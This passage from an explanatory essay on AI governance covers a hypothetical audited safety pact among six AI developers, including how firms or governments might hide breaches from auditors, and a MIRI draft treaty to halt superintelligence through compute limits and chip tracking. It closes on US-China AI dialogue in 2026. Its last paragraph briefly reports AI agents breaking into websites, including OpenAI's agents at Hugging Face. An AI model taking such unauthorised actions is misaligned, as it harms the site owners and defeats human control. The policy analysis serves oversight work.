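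The remedy depends on the cause. If the joint body has cut back its audits, more money will restore them. If auditors are suppressing what they find, more back-checks may help. If developers have learned to hide the evidence, the audits need to be more accurate, because more frequent audits would leave the average loss at $500 million. If false findings fell to 0.5 per cent, membership would be profitable on average, but the deposit would have to be about $21 billion, which the smallest developer still could not raise.

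Auditors may be unable to detect some breaches, such as a company training AI on computers it never declared. If no one can check whether a promise is being kept, the parties should drop it until someone can, because keeping it in the agreement would give them false confidence in one another.

### An outsider, and a government that orders a breach

A seventh developer, as capable as the six, might refuse to sign, release models without waiting for tests, and take some of the members' customers. Each member could lose about $313 million a year to this developer before leaving the agreement became more profitable than staying.

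Governments and other large customers could partly fix this by buying only from members in good standing. But that would fail if the outsider published its model weights, since anyone could download them and run the model privately.

The clause that lets members leave on 60 days' notice when an outsider releases a comparable model also needs changing, because it lets one outsider dissolve the whole agreement. A better clause would suspend only the duty to wait for a result. Members would keep running the tests, storing the logs and admitting auditors, and would restore the waiting period if the outsider joined. Their own models would still be safer than if nobody tested them, although a private contract can't make the outsider's model safe.

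A government order to breach the agreement is a different problem, because the member may want to comply with the agreement. The agreement already provides for suspending such a member, warning the others and keeping its deposit. However, the government may also forbid the member to tell anyone about the order. The auditors at each company could therefore send the joint body a monthly certificate confirming that nobody has restricted their access. If a certificate did not arrive, the other five members would know something was wrong even if nobody could legally explain it.

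A government determined to keep the secret could order the auditors to keep sending certificates, or move the work to a military site the auditors never visit. The six can make such interference more visible, but only other governments could prevent it, by penalizing the government responsible.

### Laws that could give the agreement force

Illinois' SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. The six developers could agree to hire whichever firm the joint body draws, provided the firm meets the state's conditions. They could also copy the agreement's cyberattack clause word for word into the safety frameworks they must publish, so that an auditor checking a developer against its framework would also check that part of the private agreement. New York's RAISE Act could add a supervising office, and California's auditor laws could add a register of auditors.

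The EU's AI Act can add a fine. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and requires providers of the most powerful ones to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in revenue could lose at most $1.2 billion, less than the $2 billion a breach is worth in the invented agreement, so the fine could supplement the deposit but not replace it. Because the fine punishes breaches of the Act rather than the agreement, the agreement would gain most if the Commission accepted the joint body's test as one way to show compliance.

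### Would competition law allow it?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous structures, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful.

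The invented agreement resembles an older scheme that the Supreme Court ruled illegal in 1941. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress designers and manufacturers, boycotted shops that sold copied designs. It audited its members' books, fined violators heavily, and ran its own trial and appeal tribunals. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment.

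European law leaves more room for agreements that benefit the public. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, because the energy savings and lower pollution outweighed the loss of choice. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. The outcomes differed because the carmakers had agreed to hold back an improvement rather than make one.

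The six developers' common safety test is closer to the washing-machine agreement. They can defend shared standards and shared auditors most easily, especially if each company sets its own release date after passing the test and never learns its rivals' plans. A joint promise to wait six months, or to refuse to deal with an outsider, would be much riskier legally. The penalty's legal risk is somewhere in between. Courts may accept it as a way of enforcing a legitimate test, but a $5.3 billion penalty makes any unlawful restraint in the agreement far more effective.

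A company should not rely on that argument when deciding whether to put down a deposit. In the United States, the developers could first ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs, who have already sued AI companies over an alleged slowdown. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection because it provides a defence against antitrust claims for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. A statute requiring the tests would be safer still, because developers would not need an agreement to run them.

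### A draft agreement between states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction, has drafted a treaty that goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades.

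The draft bans training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a limit that between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded by mid-2025. For training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the developer must show its code and data to a technical body and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission.

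To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites open to inspection. They would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so a secret run at the upper limit would take them about two years.

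The limits would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a permitted run could produce a model that would have taken nine times as many operations at the start. The draft therefore also bans research that advances general AI. Governments would check for banned research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is easier because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

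A state that breaks the agreement, or an outsider that tries to build superintelligence, would face sanctions first, then cyberattacks on its projects, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would also require a country that leaves the agreement to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. This exit rule is much stronger than Kyoto's and closer to the developers' retained deposit.

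The funding is less convincing. Members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay assessed contributions on a scale they set themselves. Late payments have disrupted the nuclear inspectorate, and these two countries would owe the whole budget, so either could stop the technical body by not paying. The Council also approves challenge inspections and decides by consensus, which would apparently let either country block an inspection of itself, as the Soviet Union could under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own checks in parallel.

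Many critics object that countries outside the treaty would carry on. The MIRI team answers that few of them could get the chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to print the finest circuits. The coalition would cut off supplies to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. It would also ban imports of their AI services and offer members supervised computing power.

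That argument is strongest now, while the supply chain is narrow, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI warn that delay will weaken it. Their historical examples are less reassuring. They want at least as many countries to comply as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they concede that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway, and they say even one superintelligence would be too many. Disabling a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the kind of war the agreement is partly meant to prevent.

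Others worry that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think it is smaller than the risk of letting a handful of people control a superintelligence. They also admit that banning research is normally a bad idea and that no government is yet willing to sign. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely will think the proposal sacrifices far too much. Even that reader can use it to see how much inspection a complete halt would require, compared with the six developers' single test.

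### The US-China dialogue in December 2026

MIRI suggests building up to its agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The United States and China have roughly reached that first stage. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence at their Washington summit in September 2026. They also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents.

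On 10 November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange ideas on testing advanced models before release. Ten days later, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he said Trump and Xi had agreed never to let AI take major military actions on its own. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen, which is more general. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

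These statements mention no inspections, penalties or limits on training. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the leaders met, his administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips, and Beijing objected. One former American official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

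The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Even the warning channel needs work before then. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would qualify. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face in July, and no treaty required anyone to tell Beijing.
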